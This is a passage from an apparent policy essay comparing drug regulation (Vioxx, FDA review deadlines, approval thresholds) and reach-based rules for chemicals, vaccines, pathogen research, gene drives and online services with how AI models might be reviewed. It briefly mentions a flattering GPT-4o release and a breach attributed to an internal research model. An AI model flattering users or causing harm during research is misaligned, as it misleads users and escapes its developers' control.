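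Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what this change cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs, which he inferred from what people bought, with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

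The model uses only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Its estimate of the law's effect therefore depends heavily on the prediction that the number would have recovered without the law. But a comparison with Britain also suggests a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61 and only 0.52 in 1966–71.

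The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate because doctors may prescribe a useless drug if they believe the company's claims, which was the reason for the law. Peltzman got a similar answer when he used experts' ratings of drugs instead, but other economists criticised his analysis, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment in the same journal. The article also leaves out any effect on safety, so although it is evidence about the cost of demanding proof that drugs work, it cannot show whether strict review as a whole is worthwhile.

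### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis, after a six-month review of trials in which about 5,000 people took the drug. Vioxx was less likely than older painkillers to cause stomach bleeding. Merck began selling it in May 1999, and more than 80 million people worldwide eventually got a prescription, an average of about 1.25 million new patients a month. In its last full year on the market, Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion.

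In March 2000 Merck finished the VIGOR trial, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks were five times as common among those taking Vioxx. According to Senator Grassley (2004), who led an inquiry into the affair, Merck gave the findings to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label did not change for nearly two years.

Some of this delay came from real uncertainty. VIGOR had no placebo group, so naproxen might have protected the heart while Vioxx had no effect on it. The published results also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which became known only later through lawsuits. But the FDA also lacked the power to dictate what a label said. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says* reports that officials took more than a year to negotiate the warning with Merck.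 David Graham, who worked on drug safety at the FDA, told the Senate that the label change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug. If the VIGOR trial counts as the first clear sign of harm, that sign came about ten months after the drug's launch, and the withdrawal came over four years later. If people had used the drug at a constant rate throughout its 64 months on the market, about four fifths of the harm would have come after the FDA had the VIGOR findings.

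*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), a study that Graham led, used the records of 1.4 million people in California who had taken painkillers of this kind. The researchers matched each of about 8,100 people with serious heart disease to as many as four similar people without it, and compared which drugs they were taking. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher on Vioxx than on its main competitor, Celebrex. But the result is based on only 68 patients who were taking Vioxx when they fell ill, and the true increase could plausibly have been from 10% to 132%.

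Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, of which about 44% would have been fatal. A few months earlier he had put the number at nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. Another FDA official objected that such estimates of deaths came from a mathematical model full of assumptions. The estimates vary enough to justify some of that scepticism, but even the lowest is very large.

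About 20 million Americans took Vioxx, so the higher estimates imply that it harmed between 1 in 230 and 1 in 140 of them. Although this side effect was not rare, it was hard to see because heart attacks are common anyway, particularly among older people with arthritis, and doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient had one.

The Vioxx case is therefore weaker evidence for longer reviews than it first appears. The FDA would probably have learned little from studying the original trials for another year. A longer review would have helped only because another trial, VIGOR, was already under way. If the FDA had taken 19 months to review Vioxx, its average for new drugs in 2001, it would have been deciding in June 2000, just as the VIGOR findings arrived.

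### The proposal to limit advertising

Merck had advertised Vioxx heavily on television, and many of the people the drug harmed may not have needed it. In *Painkiller blamed for heart-disease epidemic*, Brumfiel (2005) reported on research suggesting that doctors often prescribed it unnecessarily. Patients with no particular risk of stomach bleeding could have taken a cheaper painkiller instead.

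In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, proposed restricting advertising to the public during a new drug's first two years on the market. The label would also have carried a symbol during that time to show that the drug was new. Doctors could still have prescribed the drug to anyone who needed it, but fewer people would have asked for it because of a commercial. The proposal was meant to slow the uptake of new drugs without changing the standard for approval.

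A Senate bill the following year would have let the FDA ban such advertising for up to two years. Senators removed the provision, partly because it might have violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The law Congress passed let the FDA fine companies for misleading advertisements, order changes to labels and require further studies after approval.

Limits on advertising might have reduced the harm from Vioxx considerably, since the VIGOR trial ended well within the drug's first two years on the market. But the limits would have expired in May 2001, almost a year before the warning appeared on the label. The power to order a new label was probably the more useful reform for a case like this, because it shortened the delay in responding for every drug, including those already in use.

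### Did faster reviews cost lives?

The FDA approved Vioxx while its reviews were getting much faster. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. These are now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

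Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales and review times to estimate what patients and companies gained from getting drugs to market sooner. They put the total at $14 billion to $31 billion, and estimated that earlier access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. They meant this as an extreme upper limit, since they attributed every safety withdrawal to the law that had sped up reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

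But Philipson and colleagues counted the victims from reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. These reports implied that Vioxx had caused 1,349 deaths. The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases, 44% of them fatal, implies 38,720 to 61,600 deaths. If each victim lost 16.2 years of life, as they assumed, the loss from Vioxx alone would be about 630,000 to 1 million years, at least twice the largest estimate of what faster reviews had saved. With Graham's earlier figure of 28,000 cases, the loss would be about 200,000 years, in the middle of the range of estimated gains.

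This shows how much one popular drug can affect whether faster reviews do more good than harm. It doesn't show that they did more harm, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review too. Faster reviews bring modest gains on many drugs, and one mistake about a drug with millions of users can cancel them all. Reviewers therefore have a reason to take more care over drugs that are likely to become very popular, even if most reviews should be quick.

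Another way to look for harm is to compare drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with the rest. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues reported that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. After the FDA found errors in their data, Carpenter corrected the figures to 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or got the FDA's strongest warning.

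These percentages represent about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would matter. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over drugs whose data look worrying. Those drugs would be more likely both to run up against the deadline and to cause trouble later.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems in drugs approved just before deadlines. They suspect that hurried officials spend too little time on labels and risk-management plans. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, retested the link with corrected data and more variables, and found it neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's critics and defenders both had a stake in the result.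 The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even if it is real, deadlines could do more good than harm overall.

### How much proof to demand

The FDA usually requires trial results so good that a useless drug would achieve them by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this threshold should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working, and that one which doesn't work still has side effects. The expected harm per potential patient is then proportional to:

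α + sβ + sγn + n/N

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. The number s measures how bad the disease is compared with the side effects, and is about 10 for pancreatic cancer and 0.7 for prostate cancer. The trial gives the drug to n people and the existing treatment or a placebo to another n, and N is the number of potential patients. The third term measures the harm from delay, since each additional participant makes everybody wait a little longer for a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004.

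The regulator wants the significance threshold and trial size that minimize total expected harm to patients. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. People with pancreatic cancer usually die soon without an effective drug, so they lose little by trying one that may not work. By this standard, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

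The number of patients appears only in the last term, which is the harm that a useless drug does to the people in the trial. As this number grows, the term shrinks towards zero, and above about 200,000 patients the best threshold hardly changes. The best trial size increases with the number of patients, but slowly. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease affected about 32 million Americans in the 2015 data, and a type of viral pneumonia of similar severity affected about 15,000. The first disease has over 2,000 times as many patients, but its best trial is only 57% larger.

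By contrast, the earlier minimum of 3N/H people grew in proportion to a drug's reach, because it was based on a fixed limit on harm and left out the harm caused by delay. The new formula covers only useless drugs with typical side effects, so it doesn't apply to Vioxx, which relieved pain and had a far from typical effect on the heart.

### Beta blockers and AIDS

Opponents of an "FDA for AI", an agency whose approval AI models would need before release, often cite delays in medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* was published after a White House adviser suggested releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The essay relies mainly on two examples.

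Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are one example of late approval. According to the essay, the FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay says such delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

Despite the delay, patients with high blood pressure could get propranolol before 1978, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. The largest estimates of lives lost concern a different use of beta blockers, preventing deaths after a heart attack. The best evidence for that use came from large trials published in the early 1980s, and the FDA approved a beta blocker for it in 1981. Counting every death from the 1960s onwards would blame the FDA for not acting on evidence that nobody yet had. Americans also missed practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain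 that damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens before its maker withdrew it from general use in the 1970s.

The other example is AIDS. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental treatments. They had a strong case, because people who will probably die within a year or two should be free to take bigger risks. The same argument supports a looser threshold in pancreatic cancer.

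The first AIDS drug, AZT, shows why trials are useful. In a trial of 282 patients, 19 people died on the placebo and only one on AZT. The researchers stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved the drug in March 1987. A later, much longer trial found that AZT alone did not prolong the lives of infected people who were still healthy. Without trials, doctors could easily have concluded that AZT helped everyone with the virus or nobody at all.

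The experience with AIDS therefore supports early access for people in desperate need, but it does little to justify giving an untested product to a billion people who are mostly doing fine without it.

The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". Most of those years are spent on research and trials, however, and the FDA aims to finish the review itself in six to ten months. Even a six-month review would take up about half of such a model's useful life, so copying the FDA's timetable would be a serious mistake.

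### How often alarms turn out to be false

Critics of precaution also cite regulations against dangers that turned out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms in environmental and health regulation, and concluded that only four were. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no regulation had followed the alarm. One of the four was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

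The study cannot establish that only 5% of alarms are false, because the researchers started from examples that critics had published and so could not find mistakes that nobody had noticed. If a regulator bans a safe chemical, people stop using it, and scientists have less reason and opportunity to discover that it was safe. The study also misses products that companies never developed because they expected a refusal, like the drugs missing from Peltzman's count. But critics presumably picked their most convincing examples, so it is striking that so few survived scrutiny. The study is a useful check on the critics' examples, but it offers little guidance on how cautious regulators should be.

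### Applying the record to AI

A regulator could copy drug approval more closely for an AI tool with one job, such as reading scans, than for a general-purpose model, because a drug also has a defined use.

Drug trials also measure countable outcomes, such as heart attacks. Some AI harms can be counted too, including crashes and thefts. It is much harder to measure whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, and harder still to weigh that against the time it saves them.

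A drug's composition is also fixed. A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 contained the same substance as one sold in 1999, so five years of use produced evidence about a single product. But a chatbot may run on several models over the same period. If researchers took five years to detect a harm, the model that caused it might no longer be available, and they would not know whether later models caused the same harm.

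Detecting harm from chatbots also requires good comparisons. Graham's study was possible because a health insurer already had records of which drugs people took and who later became ill. Hardly anyone can do such a study of chatbots, because AI companies hold the records of use, while hospitals, schools and employers hold the records of what happened to people. Linking these records for volunteers would probably do more to reveal a harm like Vioxx's than another few months of testing before release.

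The harm from delaying a drug or an AI system also depends on what people can use in the meantime. Patients waiting for Vioxx had other painkillers, whereas people with AIDS in 1986 had almost nothing. People waiting for a new chatbot can usually still use last year's, so a month's delay deprives them only of the new one's improvements. Those improvements may matter little for writing emails but a lot for finding a flaw in a hospital's software before a criminal does.

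## Rules that already ask more of what spreads further

Regulators in several fields already ask for more evidence about things that spread further. Chemical companies in the European Union (EU) have to supply more test data as they sell more, and American officials give extra scrutiny to research that could make a germ more contagious. These rules show what regulators can measure and whether they can measure it before anyone is exposed.

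### Chemicals

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, sets its data requirements by how many tonnes of a substance each company makes or imports in a year. Each band adds to the one before it:

| Tonnes a year | What the company has to supply |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic data, such as flammability and, for some substances, short toxicity tests |
| 10 to 100 | Further tests, such as giving the substance to animals for 28 days, and a chemical safety report |
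| 100 to 1,000 | Proposals for longer tests, such as a 90-day animal study |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for still more tests, such as studies of fertility and offspring |

According to the law's preamble, this is because volume indicates how much people and the environment may be exposed. But the exact requirements depend on "tonnage, use and exposure", according to the *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI* on reachonline.eu, a website that reproduces the law. Some substances in the lowest band need toxicity data only if they meet certain hazard criteria, according to the same site's *Annex VII*. From 10 tonnes upwards, EcoMundo's *Understanding the REACH regulation n°1907/2006 on chemical substances* lists a chemical safety report, which covers how people will use the substance and how to control the risks.

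A company has to register a substance before selling a tonne or more of it a year, so the basic data come before deployment, but the results of the longest tests may come later. reachonline.eu's *Annex X*, which covers the highest tonnage band, requires the company to submit a proposal and a time schedule for these tests, and sales can continue while they run. If a company sells 2,000 tonnes a year and the tests take three years, it will have sold 6,000 tonnes before the results arrive. This avoids the losses from delay, but the people exposed in the meantime bear the risk.

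Tonnage is also a crude measure of exposure. A few tonnes of a perfume ingredient may touch more people's skin than thousands of tonnes of a solvent that never leaves a factory. Because the law applies the bands to each company separately, ten importers with 9 tonnes each can all stay in the lowest band, while one importer with 90 tonnes would be in the second.

Tonnes per year measures how much a company sells, not how fast its sales have grown. A company that has sold 500 tonnes annually for decades is in the same band as one that reached 500 tonnes in its first year. But a company that grows to the next threshold has to tell the authorities immediately what further information it needs, so the review expands as the tonnage grows.

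### Rotavirus vaccines

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, went on sale in the United States in 1998, and health officials recommended it for all infants. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it, but five cases were too few to establish a link. By July 1999 officials had received about 15 reports of the condition. They advised doctors to postpone using the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

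The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, therefore tested them in trials of about 70,000 and 63,000 infants before approval. For a drug that people will take for years to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines suggest testing about 1,500 people, of whom only 100 need to take it for a full year. By the rule of three, if none of those 1,500 people suffers a particular harm, we can rule out that it affects more than 1 in 500.

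Even the RotaTeq trial could rule out only a risk much larger than RotaShield's. Six of about 34,000 vaccinated infants had the bowel complication within six weeks of a dose, compared with five of about 34,000 who got a placebo. If RotaTeq had been as dangerous as RotaShield, there would have been only three or four extra cases, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. After RotaTeq and Rotarix went on sale, monitoring in several countries found roughly 1 to 5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because they prevent far more serious illness than they cause.

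Regulators demanded large trials because an earlier vaccine had already caused a specific harm. The new vaccine's reach probably mattered too, since nearly every baby would get it, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 means about 400 extra cases a year in a country with 4 million births.

Wide reach alone does not lead regulators to require new clinical trials. More than 100 million Americans get the flu vaccine in a typical year, and its makers regularly change the virus strains in it, but the FDA does not require a new trial for each change. Regulators accept this because the manufacturing process stays the same and they have decades of experience with earlier versions. This is a possible precedent for replacing the AI model in an existing service, but only if the new model is as similar to the old one as this year's flu vaccine is to last year's.

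### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some research, including controversial work on H5N1 bird flu, makes viruses more contagious or more harmful in order to learn how they might evolve. In the early 2000s, H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. Experiments on its transmission through the air, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), raised fears in 2011 that such a virus could escape from a laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 2014, after unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments of this kind. Supporters of the research argue that it helps people prepare vaccines before the same mutations arise naturally.

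The pause could end once funding agencies had a suitable review process. The US government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) covered pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent, if the pathogens were both likely to cause serious illness or death and "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in human populations". Before a project was funded, and so before the experiment began, independent experts would have to find it scientifically sound, and reviewers would have to find that its risks were justified and that there was no safer way to answer the same question.

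A planned replacement in 2024 made the condition about spread more precise. Texas Tech University's *Appendix B*, an extract from the official guidance, lists an effective reproductive number above one as one sign of efficient transmission. This means that each infected person infects more than one other on average. If each infects two others, one case leads to about 2,000 cases after ten rounds of infection, whereas if each infects only 0.8 others, the average outbreak ends after five cases, including the first.

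The reproductive number counts how many people each infected person goes on to infect, however long that takes, so it does not measure speed. Flu can go through ten rounds of infection in a month, while HIV may take many years. Both can have a reproductive number above one and keep spreading, but a health service has far longer to notice and respond to HIV. This test is about whether the spread would sustain itself.

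The day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The reason given in the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), was that unrestricted research could lead to "widespread mortality" and an impaired public health system.

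The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the earlier policy in July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, making one resistant to treatment and recreating one that has died out. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an agency can fund it after a single federal body has reviewed it, normally within 90 days. Researchers who find that their work may count as dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

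Spread therefore matters less in the current rule than it did in 2017, when the extra review applied only to pathogens capable of wide spread. Now a researcher who makes a toxin more harmful could come under the ban, even though toxins cannot spread from person to person. The policy mentions "uncontrolled spread" only as an example of a serious consequence. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from lists of regulated pathogens to a test based on what the research could lead to.

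Such a test requires difficult judgements, so it leaves more room for disagreement than a number such as 100 tonnes. In an earlier dispute, critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered an NIH-funded experiment in which researchers put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to cells. Others replied that the experiment had not made the virus more transmissible, since the original could already infect human cells, and NIH reportedly agreed that it fell outside the rules.

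Both versions of the rule work mainly through conditions on public funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, and the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The policy also does not ban the purely computational design of new pathogens, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern takes part.

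Critics worry that delay could do harm here too. Infectious disease specialists argue in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to Cobb, work NIH had flagged the year before was still on hold in August 2026, until agencies finished their guidance and set up review mechanisms.

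### Gene drives

A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. Scientists could use one to spread a gene that, for example, stops mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

Suppose that 1% of the gene copies in a wild population carry a drive that works perfectly and does its hosts no harm. If the animals mate at random, the share after n generations is:

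1 − 0.99^(2^n)

This gives about 72% after seven generations and over 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1%. Mosquitoes can go through more than ten generations in a year, so a gene released into a small part of a population could spread to nearly all of it within a year.

In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended testing gene drives in phases, from the laboratory to confined field trials and then staged releases, with monitoring afterwards. Researchers would move to the next phase only if the evidence supported it. The Academies thought that research should continue, but that there was not yet enough evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment. They were cautious because the organisms could spread and persist, and people might be unable to reverse the effects.

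This advice was not legally binding. It also shows a weakness of staged release, because a gene drive may move from a small trial to the next stage on its own. The stages before release therefore matter more than they would for a chatbot, and some researchers are designing drives that die out after a few generations so that a small trial stays small. NIH is still developing its own approach and plans to add material on organisms modified with gene drives, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft biosafety policy.

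### Large online services

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission applied these duties to ChatGPT, classing it as a very large online search engine because it can search the web.

The EU has classified ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections, public security and users' physical and mental well-being. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that OpenAI will have to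 pay for a yearly outside audit and open data to approved researchers, and that fines can reach 6% of a company's global revenue. In Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, attributes the extra scrutiny to the designated services' "large impact on our citizens and society".

The Commission designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day. Both opened in the mid-2000s and took about two decades to reach designation, while ChatGPT took less than four years. All three got the same four months to comply, because the threshold depends only on how many users a service has.

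That makes the rule slow to apply to a fast-growing service. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and about 120 million for the six months to September. The designation came 11 months after that, when the latest figure was 159.1 million. ChatGPT will have been far above the threshold for well over a year when the extra duties begin to apply. Reddit, with up to 57.2 million users, and Roblox, with 46.6 million, were much closer to the threshold when they came under the same duties.

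The count also covers only users of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, and that the new duties apply to the search function. The companies supply the figures themselves, as Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes.

Most of these duties apply after a service has become popular, but one applies before deployment. A very large service must assess its risks once a year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This suits how new AI models reach people, since the largest launches go to a service's existing users. However, the company does the assessment itself and does not need the Commission's approval to launch.

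It is unclear how much this duty would have helped with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have argued that a personality update was not a critical new function. If the duty had applied, the company would at least have had to consider users' mental well-being before the release, which might have led to a test for flattery. But an assessment based only on OpenAI's existing tests would still have missed the flattery.

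### Reach in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health and safety. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model.

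The main trigger is the amount of computation used in training, not reach. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, a number the developer can know before release. The Commission can also classify a smaller model on other grounds, including its reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact due to its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of ordinary registered users also counts, but has no fixed threshold.

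Counting businesses makes sense for a model that others build on. If 10,000 businesses each serve 2,000 customers with the same model, a fault could affect 20 million people. But a business that uses the model monthly to edit a newsletter counts as much as a hospital that uses it every minute.

The developer of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. A model that comes under these duties only because of its business users must already have been available to them, so its reach cannot prompt a review before its first release. Reach can still lead to more testing of later versions.

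### What triggers the extra scrutiny

| Field | Trigger | Extra duty | When it applies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in the EU | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year per company | More test data | Basic data before sale, but some long tests after it | Volume indicates exposure |
| Rotavirus vaccines | A known complication in an earlier vaccine | Trials with over 60,000 infants | Before approval | To rule out a repeat of RotaShield |
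| Pathogen research, US rules of 2017 | Likely wide spread together with serious disease | Expert review | Before funding | Danger of a pandemic |
| Pathogen research, US rules of 2026 | Any of seven dangerous outcomes that could seriously harm society | Funding ban, or review in uncertain cases | Before funding | Deaths, and damage to health services and the economy |
| Gene drives, US advice of 2016 | Ability to spread through a wild population | Testing in phases | Before and during release | Effects may be irreversible |
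| Online services in the EU | 45 million monthly users | Risk assessment, audits and data access | Mostly after the threshold, but before critical new functions | Large effect on society |
| General-purpose AI in the EU | Mainly training calculations, with reach as another ground | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Before release for calculations, after it for reach | Harm can spread through many products |

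Stricter requirements for things that spread further are established practice, but none of these rules is triggered by speed. The chemicals law and the Digital Services Act are based on reach or something close to it, while the gene-drive advice and the 2017 pathogen rule cover things that spread by themselves. The strictest requirements before deployment apply to things that can spread widely and also pose a specific danger. When reach is the only concern, regulators tend to ask for more evidence once a product is in use.

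### Why speed is hard to use

Speed is hard to use as a trigger for review before release because a new product has no users yet, so a regulator would have to rely on a forecast. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new apps will reach 45 million users within a year. If the regulator flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will send 58 apps to a stricter review, including about 50 that won't become that popular, and miss two that will. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a "research preview", and its staff later said they had not expected it to become so popular, so even an honest forecast by the company might not have triggered a stricter review.

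Companies would also have a reason to forecast low. A regulator could penalize inaccurate forecasts, but that would hurt companies whose products turned out unexpectedly good. It could instead order a review once a product gained, say, 5 million users in a month. This would catch a fast-growing product earlier than a threshold of 45 million users. But the first few million users would already have the product, and more would join during the review unless the company stopped accepting them.

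A rule modelled on the chemicals law could spare regulators from forecasting how fast a product will spread. A company would choose how many users it wants to serve, supply enough evidence for that number and supply more before exceeding it. If demand were higher than that number, new customers would have to wait. This would work for a chatbot that runs on the company's computers, but not for a model that anyone can download.

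Forecasts are also unnecessary when a company gives a new model to existing users, because it knows how many there are and when it plans to switch them. A regulator could set a threshold using those figures, but on a service with a billion users, even a trivial change such as a new font would cross it. The Digital Services Act avoids this by requiring an assessment only when a new function could have a critical effect on the risks. At present, the company decides first which functions meet that test.

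## Reviewing AI research before there is a product

The EU's duty to assess a new function applies when a company is about to launch it. By then, researchers have already chosen the goal, collected the data and trained the model, and changing any of these may be expensive. Reviewers who examined the research itself could raise problems earlier, when they would cost less to fix.

In machine learning, a result may also become a product quickly. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training models to reason, along with R1, a model that anyone could download. Nine days later, Microsoft was offering R1 to its business customers. By contrast, a laboratory that finds a promising drug molecule has years of trials ahead, so most questions about the drug can wait.

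Some harm also occurs before anyone plans a release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that only OpenAI used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs.

### What ethics boards leave out

American universities already review research on people before it begins. An institutional review board checks, among other things, that the risks to subjects are reasonable and that the subjects have agreed to take part. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

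Suppose researchers want to build a program that recognises faces in a crowd. If they photograph 50 volunteers, an ethics board will ask whether the volunteers consented and whether the pictures are secure, but not what a secret police force could do with the program. If the researchers use pictures that are already public, the board may not review the project at all. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that many boards decline to review AI research that doesn't directly involve human subjects.

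The restriction probably does some good. Without it, a board could stop a study of whether minimum wages reduce employment because its members disliked the policy the results might support. *Responsible research impact*, an article on the ethics of research that aims to influence society, warns that leaving such questions to an approval committee could needlessly limit academic freedom.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, suggests a more modest change in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It recommends that boards also try to reduce risks to people who are not research subjects but may be exposed to harm by the research. A board following this advice could ask who would suffer if a test of hacking ability went wrong, without judging every later use of the results. But the federal rules mainly cover government-funded research on people, so they would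 not apply to a company that trains a model with its own money.

### Deployment as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that experimentation continues after the research ends. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and considers introducing one to be an experiment on society, whether or not anyone describes it that way. Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display, was experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. For example, after more than 50 years of nuclear power, people know a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for 10,000 years.

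On this view, the current rules are rather odd. A psychologist usually needs a review board's approval to study how a chatbot affects 50 students, while a company can give the same chatbot to 50 million people without such approval.

Van de Poel doesn't think that informed consent can solve the problem. A developer cannot tell people about risks that nobody knows, and if everyone affected had to agree, a single person could block a technology that would help millions. He instead examined three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their requirements into 16 conditions:

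| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects; be able and willing to change or stop; contain risks; scale up consciously; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; avoid weakening society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting people's choices | Inform them; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give them influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
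| Fairness | Protect vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

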